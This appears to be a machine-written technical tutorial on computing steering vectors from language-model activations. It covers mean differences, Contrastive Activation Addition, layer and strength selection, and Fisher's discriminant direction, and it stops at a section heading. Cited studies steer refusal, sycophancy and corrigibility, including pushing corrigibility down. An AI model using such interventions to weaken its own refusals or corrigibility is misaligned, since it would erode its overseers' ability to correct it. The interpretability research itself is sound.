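# Building steering vectors from mean differences and discriminant directions in language model activations

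## What are activations, feature directions and steering vectors?

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the internal state of a language model while the model runs, to change what it writes. The prompt and the model's weights (the parameters set by training) stay the same. Researchers have used steering vectors to make chat models refuse or accept requests, to shift the sentiment of a text and to switch the language of the output. They compute most such vectors by averaging the internal state over texts that show a concept and subtracting the average over texts that do not. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training of the weights) and takes little compute to apply.

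### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer; in Braun's example, "cat" becomes 1777. A lookup table turns each integer into a vector. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model picks a next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

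For steering, the important detail is how the layers change the vectors. A layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in; it does not replace that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total at each token position the residual stream, and described it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a small feedforward network, the MLP, works on each position separately. Writing h(ℓ) for the residual stream after layer ℓ,

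h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ).

This equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. If we apply it layer by layer, the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever enters the stream therefore stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 13 is thus still part of the sum that layer 14 and later layers take as input.

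An activation, h, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model in Braun's experiments, each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a prompt of 50 tokens produces 1,600 activations, or about 6.5 million numbers. The individual numbers mean little, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves exactly the same with different numbers in its stream. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the residual stream rather than meaningful coordinates.

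### Clouds of activations

Activations with 4,096 dimensions are impossible to picture, so this example uses activations with only two numbers, which makes each text a point on a plane. Four texts with activations (1, 1), (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 5) have a mean of (4, 3). The variance along an axis is the average squared distance from the mean along that axis, which is 5 horizontally and 2.5 vertically. The covariance shows whether the two coordinates move together. It is the average of each point's horizontal deviation from the mean multiplied by its vertical deviation, which is 3.5 here. It is positive because points to the right of the mean also lie above it, so the points form a thin ellipse that leans to the right. The covariance matrix is a table with the variances on the diagonal and the covariance off it.

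We can draw a second cloud of the same shape directly above the first, where the lower cloud comes from texts without some concept and the upper one from texts with it. The arrow from the lower centre to the upper centre is the mean difference, Δ = μ₊ − μ₋. It points straight up, although both ellipses lean to the right. The within-class covariance, Σ, describes how activations scatter around the centre of their own cloud, which gives the ellipses their shape. In a real model with 4,096-dimensional activations, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few hundred texts.

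Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and doubling the length of either vector doesn't change this value.

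### Features as directions

Steering by addition makes sense only if concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions. That assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. It treats an activation as a weighted sum,

h = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + noise,

where dᵢ is the feature direction of feature i and fᵢ is the amount of that feature in the text. (Σᵢ with an index means a sum; Σ alone is the covariance matrix.) A complaint in French about a hotel would have large amounts of "French" and "complaint", and an amount near zero for almost everything else.

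The strong form of the hypothesis says that all or nearly all features are directions, while the weak form says only that some are. Braun judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers and the weak form well supported. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar verdict in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, and treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in what they count as the same representation.

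Even where the sum holds, the directions cannot all be independent. A 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, and a model that covers most of the topics people write about presumably needs many more features. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent the extra features by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 (0.016) in absolute value, and the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension, as *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains.

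The price is interference. To read the amount of feature i one can take the dot product of h with dᵢ (of length 1), which gives

dᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σⱼ fⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ) + noise, with j running over all the other features.

If 50 other features are present with amount 1, and each overlaps by 1/64 with a random sign, the errors mostly cancel and leave about 0.11. If all the signs agree, the errors add up to 0.78, nearly as much as the feature itself. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each text contains few features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions are needed. Suppose there are m possible features and at most k occur in one text. For the worst-case error to stay below ε, each overlap must stay below about ε/k. For a fixed ε, random directions in d dimensions achieve this once d is around k² log m. The paper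 also proves a nearly matching lower bound for every scheme that reads features linearly. So m can grow exponentially with d if k stays small.

That proof shows only what could fit, so it doesn't establish what models store. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large models remains a hypothesis. The best-known evidence for it is that single neurons respond to unrelated concepts, but this can also happen when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

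### Adding a vector

The steering operation itself is one line:

h → h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. If v happens to equal one feature direction dⱼ, the amount of that feature rises from fⱼ to fⱼ + α and every other term in the sum stays as it was. If v equals dⱼ + 0.3dₖ, feature k rises too, by 0.3α, whether or not anybody wanted it to.

Switching a model's output from English to Chinese is a simple test of steering, because the script of a single token shows whether it worked. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) averaged the layer-16 activations of Llama 3.1 8B over English Wikipedia articles and over Chinese ones, then subtracted the English average from the Chinese. They added the difference to activations from English text. On 10,000 tokens not used to build the vector,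 the model's next token was Chinese 59% of the time and clearly not Chinese 17% of the time. The rest were tokens, such as punctuation, that don't belong to a single language. After they tuned the steering strength α on separate text, the figures became 68% and 11%. Choosing the best α for each token separately still gave only 79% Chinese, because some activations, mostly those in the middle of a word, did not switch at any strength.

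In this example, English and Chinese Wikipedia differ in language, but their articles probably also differ in typical subjects, and a difference of averages includes both. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that even when a model represents a concept linearly, a direction computed from a finite set of contrasting texts can contain other factors that happen to vary with the concept.

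### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from activations whether a concept is present. In the usual linear case, a researcher labels each activation h as 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, then fits a weight vector b so that the dot product b·h predicts the label. Garg and colleagues use two features, "cat" and "happy", to show why b can differ from the feature direction. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) detects "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with the "cat" vector and 0 with the "happy" vector, but it points 45 degrees away from the "cat" vector. A probe has to be insensitive to other features, so it can point well away from the direction in which its own feature moves the activation. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the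 model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network used to look for many features at once, without labels. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list z of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each latent's value by a fixed vector, called that latent's decoder direction, and adding the results. In the standard form given by Barez and colleagues, training minimises the squared distance between h and its rebuilt version, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in z, which pushes latents to zero. The network could also reduce the penalty by shrinking the values in z and lengthening the decoder directions, so designers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. The rebuilt activation has the same form as the sum Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, with latent values in place of the amounts and decoder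 directions in place of the feature directions. However, the latents and their directions may not match the features that the model itself uses. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, and latents can duplicate one another, or one can absorb part of another's concept.

### How researchers score steering

The easiest score to compute comes from multiple-choice questions. Braun steers a preference for small immediate rewards, among other behaviours, and tests it with questions such as whether the model would like 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The score is the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, and the steering effect is the change in that gap when the vector is applied. Braun also counts the share of questions on which the gap moves the wrong way, because the average can look good even when there are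 many of these. To measure how well the behaviour responds to steering, Braun fits a line to the average gap at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and takes its slope.

Shifting one answer token doesn't show that steering can change a page of prose, so other studies let the steered model write freely and have a second model grade the text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to grade each response 0, 1 or 2 for expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. It combines the grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a fluent, relevant answer without the concept scores 0. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. On Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, adding the mean difference raised concept expression by 0.31 points but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26.

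Researchers test for side effects because of losses like these. Yang and colleagues also run steered models on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to harmful requests, and find that side effects generally grow with the strength of the intended effect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) looks for spillover between behaviours. It first finds how strongly each behaviour can be steered before the text degenerates, then measures how quickly 67 behaviours change as the strength rises. The damage also depends on the target. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method largely preserved Llama-3.3-70B's abilities when steering it towards compassion, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 16 points when steering it towards honesty. The method had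 treated neutral text as insufficiently honest and steered that too.

A good score on all of these tests would show that a direction influences behaviour, but not that it is the model's own representation of the concept. As Barez and colleagues warn, one intervention can move several features together and reach the desired output by an unintended route. A researcher can choose a steering vector without establishing that stronger claim. Given activations from texts with a concept and texts without it, the researcher has to decide whether to add a mean difference, the weights of a probe or a selection of SAE decoder directions.

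## How is a steering vector computed from two sets of activations?

The mean difference takes little compute because it requires only ordinary runs of the model and some averaging. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) report that they can build a steering vector for Llama 2 7B Chat in under five minutes on a single GPU. The harder part is choosing the texts, the layer and the strength.

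### The recipe

Suppose a researcher wants to steer a chat model towards small immediate rewards, the behaviour behind Braun's question about 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The researcher collects a few hundred questions of this kind and makes two texts from each. One ends with the letter of the impatient answer, the other with the letter of the patient answer. Next comes the place to record. Braun takes the output of layer 13 at the position of the answer letter. The model reads from left to right, so the activation there can reflect both the question and the answer. The rest is arithmetic:

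```
input: texts with the concept, texts without it,
       layer ℓ, token position t, strength α

for each text x in either set:
    run the model on x
    h(x) ← residual stream after layer ℓ at position t

μ₊ ← average of h(x) over the texts with the concept
μ₋ ← average of h(x) over the texts without it
Δ  ← μ₊ − μ₋

while the model writes its answer:
    after layer ℓ, at every position after the prompt:
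        h ← h + αΔ
```

When α = 1, adding αΔ to the average activation without the concept gives the average activation with it, since μ₋ + Δ = μ₊.

### Variants of the recipe

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Its method, Activation Addition, pads the prompts to the same number of tokens and subtracts their activations position by position. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the activations of the user's prompt. In GPT-2-XL, a vector for weddings raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer. A weakness of using a single pair is that the vector also includes incidental differences between the two prompts.

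The pseudocode above shows Contrastive Activation Addition, a method by Panickssery and colleagues that averages over hundreds of pairs. They tested a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to oneself) on Llama 2 13B Chat with 50 new questions. The average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = −1. Their sycophancy vector had a much smaller effect. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering and 0.56 at α = −1, but at α = 1 it fell to 0.60 when it should have risen.

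Some targets, such as fantasy stories, have no natural opposite to subtract, and using the average of their activations alone works badly. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, trace the problem to a large offset that all activations share. In GPT-2 XL, the lists of tokens most aligned with the raw averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the average over general training text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". On six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, this subtraction raised the accuracy of a steered GPT-J-6B from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15, although it did not help at every layer.

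Mean-centring gives a shorter vector in the same direction as the ordinary mean difference Δ, but only if the general sample contains the same kinds of text as the target set. If texts with the concept make up a share p of the general sample, the overall mean is pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, and subtracting it from μ₊ leaves (1 − p)Δ. Any other difference between the general sample and the target set also enters the vector.

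In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues used the same subtraction on models that write out long chains of reasoning. They generated solutions to 500 tasks and had GPT-4o mark the passages in which the reasoning model expressed uncertainty, tested an example or backtracked (dropped one approach for another). For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the marked passages, including the token just before each passage, where the model switches into the behaviour. They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset. Adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

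*Representation Engineering* (2023) mainly uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. As the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure, the researcher asks the model how much of a concept a text contains, records the activation at the last token and applies PCA to the differences between such activations. Write δᵢ for the difference within pair i. The first principal component of the uncentred differences is the unit vector u that maximises the average of (u·δᵢ)², and this average equals

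(u·Δ)² + the variance of the differences along u.

If the mean difference Δ is long compared with the spread of the differences, the first principal component u points almost along Δ. If the differences vary strongly in some unrelated direction, u can turn towards that direction, while Δ does not. Standard PCA software also subtracts the mean from its inputs, which here would remove Δ. Flipping the sign of a random half of the differences avoids this. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researcher still needs labels to know which way to push the activations.

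Two other methods also use differences of means. Inference-Time Intervention (Li and colleagues, 2023) works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. As Panickssery and colleagues describe it, the method uses probes to pick out a small number of heads whose activations distinguish true from false answers, then shifts each head's activations along the line from its "false" mean to its "true" mean. For persona vectors, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the writing of the contrasting prompts. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) adopt that procedure in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* and point out that the vector is still a difference of means.

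### Paired and unpaired texts

Some papers average the differences within pairs and others subtract one average from another. On the same data the results are identical:

(1/n) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ h⁺ᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ h⁻ᵢ = μ₊ − μ₋.

Shuffling the partners would change the individual differences but not their mean, Δ. Pairing helps because the researcher can match the content of the two texts. If both contain the same question about money, whatever the question contributes equally to both activations cancels in the subtraction. If the two sets are collected separately, one may by chance contain more questions about money, and the effect of the extra questions stays in the vector.

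Pairing cannot cancel differences caused by the format itself. In multiple-choice pairs, one text ends in "A" and the other in "B", and Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by letter. If "A" is the matching answer in 60% of pairs, the vector includes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the difference between the letters' activations. An even split removes this letter component from the average, but the individual differences still fall into two groups. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) found such a split in real activations, along an answer-polarity axis that came from the question format rather than the target behaviour.

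An advantage of unpaired sets is that they can consist of what a model actually did. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a sycophancy vector this way in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire. They asked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model exam questions, kept the conversations in which its first answer was correct, and then challenged that answer. The model switched to a wrong answer in 2,217 conversations and held firm in 2,489. The researchers averaged the layer-17 activations over all tokens of each final reply, then subtracted the "held firm" mean from the "gave in" mean, which produced a vector of length 3.711. If a model gives in more often on certain subjects, the vector partly encodes the subject.

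### How many texts does it take?

A researcher never has the true means, only averages over the texts at hand. Suppose that the texts are independent draws and that both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ. The mean of n activations then misses the true mean by an expected squared distance of trace(Σ)/n, where trace(Σ) is the sum of the variances over all coordinates. The errors of the two means are independent, so their expected squares add:

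E‖Δ̂ − Δ‖² = trace(Σ)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋).

Here Δ̂ is the estimate, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of texts with and without the concept.

Suppose the true Δ has length 10 and each of the 4,096 coordinates has variance 1, so the trace is 4,096. With 50 texts per class, the expected squared error is 4,096 × 2/50, or about 164. The error vector is then about 12.8 long, which is longer than Δ. An error spread over so many dimensions is almost orthogonal to Δ, so by Pythagoras the estimate is about √(100 + 164) = 16.2 long, and its cosine similarity with Δ is about 10/16.2 = 0.62. With 500 texts per class, the squared error falls to about 16 and the cosine similarity rises to 0.93.

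The noise also distorts the steering vector's strength. The 50-text estimate is 62% longer than the true vector, and nearly all of the extra length comes from directions unrelated to the concept. If the researcher rescales the estimate to length 10, its component along the true Δ is only about 6.2.

Adding texts to only one side helps little. With 50 positive texts, even an unlimited supply of negative ones only halves the squared error, to 82, and raises the cosine from 0.62 to 0.74. Pairing the texts can help more. If 80% of the variance comes from content that both members of a pair share, 50 pairs give a squared error of about 33, a fifth of the unpaired value, and a cosine of 0.87.

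Braun measured how quickly real steering vectors converge as pairs are added. For each of 36 behaviours, he computed vectors from random subsets of a 500-pair set and compared them with the vector from the full set. For most behaviours, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures somewhat overstate convergence to the true vector, because the full set contains every subset. Even if the true Δ were zero, a vector from 150 of the 500 pairs would have an expected cosine of about √(150/500) = 0.55 with the full vector. Under the error model above, a cosine of 0.95 with the 500-pair vector corresponds to about 0.93 with the true one. The correction is small, so Braun's default of 250 pairs seems adequate for most of these behaviours.

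### How the choice of texts changes the vector

Using more texts brings the estimate closer to the true mean difference for that kind of text, but a different kind of text can have a different mean difference. Braun varied whether the training prompts included a filled-in answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The seven usable combinations gave vectors for the same behaviour with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. The vectors differ partly because, at the recorded position, the model is about to choose an answer when no letter is filled in, but about to write whatever follows the letter when one is.

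Despite these differences, all seven kinds of vector shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, and none was consistently best. Dissimilar vectors can have similar effects if they share a component along a direction that changes the answer. For example, two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.3 with such a direction, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of only 0.09 with each other.

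The vectors built from instructions also converged much faster. When the answer was not filled in, ten pairs were usually enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector. However, every positive prompt for a given behaviour contained the same kind of added text, which probably shifted all the activations in a similar way. Fast convergence therefore shows that the pairs have similar activation differences, but not that those differences represent the behaviour.

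Fel and colleagues found a much larger effect of the training texts when they compared three sycophancy vectors. Here sycophancy means the share of answers that a model changes after the user challenges them. The vectors came from these contrasts:

- **Two models.** The researchers took conversations in which a preference-trained model gave in, and subtracted the mean activation of the model before preference training from the mean after it.
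- **Bare letters.** They used only the earlier model and contrasted replies that gave in with replies that held firm, where each reply was a single answer letter.
- **Short sentences.** They made the same contrast with a few words added, such as an apology before the new answer or a statement of confidence before the old one.

They steered with each vector at the layer where it had the largest effect. The short-sentence vector worked best: changing its strength moved sycophancy between 0% and 90%, and the replies stayed more coherent than with the other vectors. It also needed only one model, so it took half the computation of the two-model vector. A random direction lowered sycophancy to 43%, so some of the drop at high strength may come from disturbing the model in general. But the short-sentence vector lowered it much further, to 0%, and a general disturbance would not easily explain the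 rise to 90%.

The texts may have mattered much more in one study than in the other because the studies measured different things. Braun scored the next answer letter and averaged over 36 behaviours, whereas Fel and colleagues scored whole replies for one behaviour. A sentence of apology gives the model more to represent about giving in than a letter alone does, but it also adds politeness to the vector.

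### Choosing the layer

The layer has to be late enough for the model to represent the concept and early enough for later layers to act on the change. On Llama 2 7B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the network. For refusal, the separation appeared abruptly between layers 9 and 10. When they steered at each layer separately, the effects were largest around layer 13 of 32, and at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of 48, perhaps because a topic tied to a few words needs less processing than a behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses layer 40 because it is in the middle of the range where a probe was most accurate and leaves half the network to act on the change.

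Testing steering at every layer takes many runs, so several groups predict the best layer. Venhoff and colleagues use attribution patching, which takes the dot product of a vector with the gradient of the model's output to estimate how much adding the vector would change that output. One backward pass supplies the gradients for all layers. Venhoff and colleagues skip the earliest layers, where the vectors mostly reflect particular tokens, and choose layer 12 for all four behaviours in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

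Nguyen and colleagues' method, TopoSteer, chooses which layer to steer using only the activations that went into the steering vector. An earlier method, LayerNavigator, scores layers higher when the two classes separate well and the differences between paired activations point the same way. TopoSteer rescales each coordinate to a common spread, then measures the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting all the pair differences. It picks the layer where this length is greatest. On six personality traits, Llama-3-8B gave the intended answer an average probability of 83.4% when steered at TopoSteer's layer, compared with 81.3% at LayerNavigator's layer, 80.0% at a random layer and 77.6% without steering.

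The paper's other results make it unclear why the score works. On Qwen2.5-7B, all methods, including random choice, came within 0.4 points of one another when steering at one layer. The largest gains came on Qwen2.5-3B, from a variant that first scales every pair difference to length 1. When steering at three layers at once, this variant reached 79.7%, compared with 61.1% for the standard score and 64.3% without steering. The paper argues that the extent of the differences matters and that earlier methods overlook it, yet its best variant discards their lengths.

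Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, steer only at layers where the two class means fall on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction. The shared offset that Jorgensen and colleagues described can therefore affect which layers pass. For example, means at −1 and 1 would pass, but means at 5 and 25 would fail even though they are ten times as far apart.

### Choosing the strength

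A given α can mean very different things at different layers, because activations usually grow longer with depth. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore defines the strength relative to the activation:

h → h + α‖h‖v̂, where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1.

At α = 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as the activation at that position, in any layer of any model. Venhoff and colleagues get a similar scale by giving each vector the length of the mean activation at its layer. Both conventions discard the length of Δ, so α = 1 no longer moves one class mean onto the other.

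Raising the strength does not simply produce more of the concept. Panickssery and colleagues limited their range after large multipliers made the text worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain part of this with a simplified model in which the steered activation goes straight to the output layer. Steering then adds αM(z) to the logit of each token z, where M(z) measures how strongly the vector favours that token. The logarithm of the token's probability changes with α at the rate

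M(z) − the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities.

As the steering strength α grows, probability moves to tokens with high M, and the average M rises. A typical token becomes more likely until the average exceeds its M, then becomes less likely. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability, so at extreme strengths the model repeats a few tokens. In the paper's setting, tokens that belong to the concept peak at a higher α than the others, which leaves a useful range of strengths between the peaks. The peaks also depend on the prompt, so no single α is ideal for every prompt. These predictions were checked on eleven language models.

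Addition also changes the length of the activation. The next layer first rescales its input to a standard size, so a long added vector shrinks everything else the activation contained. Scaling h + αv back to the original length of h shrinks the other content in the same way. Dang and Ngo avoid this by using a rotation. They choose a plane that contains the steering direction, rotate the part of the activation that lies in the plane, and leave the rest unchanged. If an activation of length 100 has a part of length 20 in the plane, rotation can set its component along the steering direction anywhere from −20 to 20. The total length stays at 100 and the content outside the plane keeps its full size, but the steering strength is limited to that range.

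This method kept the text's perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model) below the authors' threshold over the full circle of angles on all eight models tested. Two earlier rotation methods often exceeded the threshold, especially on small models. The test excluded ordinary addition because it has no angle to vary. The new method also steers at fewer layers than the earlier rotations, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from keeping the length constant and how much from leaving some layers alone.

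## What does discriminant analysis say about the direction between two means?

The mean difference Δ depends only on the centres of the two clouds of activations. Linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936, also uses their shape, described by the covariance matrix Σ. It usually gives a different direction, w = Σ⁻¹Δ, so a researcher with two labelled sets of activations has at least two candidates for a steering vector. We can work out algebraically how far apart the two directions can be and what adding each to an activation would change.

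### The direction that separates the classes best

Take any direction v and compute its dot product with every activation, written vᵀh. Each activation becomes a single number. The class means of these numbers are vᵀΔ apart, and within each class the numbers have variance vᵀΣv. Fisher's criterion divides the squared gap by the variance:

J(v) = (vᵀΔ)² / (vᵀΣv).

J(v) is the square of the discriminability index d′, which is the gap between the class means measured in standard deviations. Doubling the length of v doubles both the gap and the standard deviation, so J(v) depends only on the direction of v.

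The maximum is easiest to find in coordinates that make the clouds round. Let S be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ, and let u = Sv. Then vᵀΣv is the squared length of u, vᵀΔ equals uᵀ(S⁻¹Δ), and

J = (uᵀS⁻¹Δ)² / ‖u‖².

For a given length of u, its dot product with the fixed vector S⁻¹Δ is largest when u points along that vector. Converting back with v = S⁻¹u gives v proportional to S⁻¹S⁻¹Δ = Σ⁻¹Δ, which is w. The maximum is ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. Its square root, the Mahalanobis distance between the two means, is the largest d′ that any direction can have.

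### The same direction from the log-odds

One can also start from probabilities. Suppose that each class follows a Gaussian distribution and that both have the same covariance Σ. The density of a class with mean μ is then proportional to exp(−½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)). The log-odds of an activation h are the logarithm of the probability that it comes from a text with the concept, divided by the probability that it does not. When both classes are equally common, the log-odds are

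½(h − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₋) − ½(h − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₊).

If we multiply this out, the two copies of ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h cancel, and what remains is linear in h:

log-odds = wᵀ(h − m), where m = (μ₊ + μ₋)/2 is the midpoint between the means.

With equal class sizes, the best rule assigns h to the class with the concept whenever wᵀh exceeds wᵀm. Its accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Unequal class sizes only add a constant to the threshold.

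Fisher's ratio requires no assumption about the form of the distributions, but it compares only directions. The Gaussian argument gives a stronger result: if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no classifier, linear or curved, outperforms one based on w. If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms do not cancel and the best boundary is curved.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, fits log-odds of this linear form, so it also finds w when given unlimited Gaussian data with equal covariance. But with only a few hundred texts in 4,096 dimensions, some flat boundary almost always separates the two sets perfectly. Unregularised logistic regression then moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, which may not be perpendicular to w.

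### A worked example

Suppose a model represents truth along t = (1, 0), and the truth feature is 2 units larger for true statements than for false ones. A second feature, formality, lies along f = (0.6, 0.8) and varies independently of truth, with variance 4. Noise adds a variance of 0.25 in every direction, and half of the statements are true.

Formality has the same average in both classes, so it drops out of the subtraction and Δ = (2, 0). It does not drop out of the within-class covariance:

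```
Σ = 4 × | 0.36  0.48 | + 0.25 × | 1  0 | = | 1.69  1.92 |
        | 0.48  0.64 |          | 0  1 |   | 1.92  2.81 |

w = Σ⁻¹Δ = (1 / 1.0625) × |  2.81  −1.92 | × | 2 | = |  5.29 |
                          | −1.92   1.69 |   | 0 |   | −3.61 |
```

The number 1.0625 is the determinant of Σ. The angle between w and Δ is the arctangent of 3.61/5.29, or 34 degrees.

The vertical coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so by itself it gives no information about truth. But it does vary with formality, which also adds variance to the horizontal coordinate. Subtracting 0.68 times the vertical coordinate from the horizontal one removes most of this added variance. The total variance falls from 1.69 to 0.38, while the gap between the class means stays at 2. Along Δ, the standard deviation is 1.3, so d′ is 2/1.3 = 1.54 and classification accuracy is 78%. Along w, d′ rises to 3.25 and accuracy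 to 95%.

To see what each vector does as a steering vector, we can rewrite w as a sum of the two feature directions:

(5.29, −3.61) = 8.00t − 4.52f.

For each unit of truth that w adds, it removes about 0.56 units of formality. Adding enough of w to raise truth by 2 units, the full class gap, lowers formality by 1.13, more than half its standard deviation. Adding Δ raises truth by 2 without changing formality.

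With one other feature of variance s², a cosine c between the two feature directions and noise of variance σ², the general result is

w ∝ t − [c·s²/(s² + σ²)]f.

Here the bracketed term is 0.6 × 4/4.25 = 0.56. The side effect therefore grows with the overlap between the directions and with the variance of the other feature.

This verdict on w depends on how later layers use the activation. Suppose a researcher measures formality with the dot product fᵀh. Adding one unit of truth along t raises fᵀh by 0.6 because the two directions overlap. Adding the same unit along w also removes 0.56 units of formality, which almost cancels the rise, so fᵀh changes by less than 0.04. By this measure w looks nearly free of side effects and Δ does not, although the opposite is true of the feature amounts. If later layers also compute formality as fᵀh, w would disturb them less than Δ, but if they correct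 for the overlap with truth, Δ has fewer side effects.

### When the two directions agree

The vectors w and Δ point the same way when Σ⁻¹Δ = kΔ for some number k, which is equivalent to ΣΔ = Δ/k. This means Δ is an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that Σ stretches without turning. The eigenvectors of Σ are the axes of the elliptical cloud. If the cloud is round (isotropic), every direction is an axis, so w and Δ always point the same way. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) proves the same condition in a lemma about steering vectors.

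The vectors w and Δ can agree whether the concept is easy or hard to detect. In the worked example, they would agree if formality were at right angles to truth, and the accuracy would be 98%. They would also agree if formality lay exactly along the truth direction, but the accuracy would be only 69%, because no other coordinate could help remove the disturbance.

Statisticians have studied the same comparison as a choice between two classifiers, naive Bayes and Fisher's rule. Naive Bayes ignores correlations between variables, so it classifies along Δ if each variable is first rescaled to variance 1. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) shows that naive Bayes then does as well as Fisher's rule only when Δ is an eigenvector of Σ. In one of the paper's examples, naive Bayes has an error rate of 30.9% (d′ = 1) and Fisher's rule has an error rate of 6.7% (d′ = 3).

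Computing w does not require separating the classes before measuring the covariance. The total covariance, which measures deviations from the overall mean, also contains the distance between the classes:

Σ_total = Σ + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ,

where p is the share of texts with the concept. The Sherman–Morrison formula for inverting such a sum gives

Σ_total⁻¹Δ = Σ⁻¹Δ / (1 + p(1 − p)ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

The denominator is a single number, so the direction is the same. In the example, the denominator is 3.64, so the total covariance gives (1.45, −0.99) instead of the (5.29, −3.61) from the within-class covariance. Ordinary least squares, which fits a linear function of the activations to the labels, also finds the direction of w because it uses the total covariance. The steering vectors from the two covariances still differ in length, so comparing them without matching their lengths would compare different steering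 strengths.

### How far apart they can be

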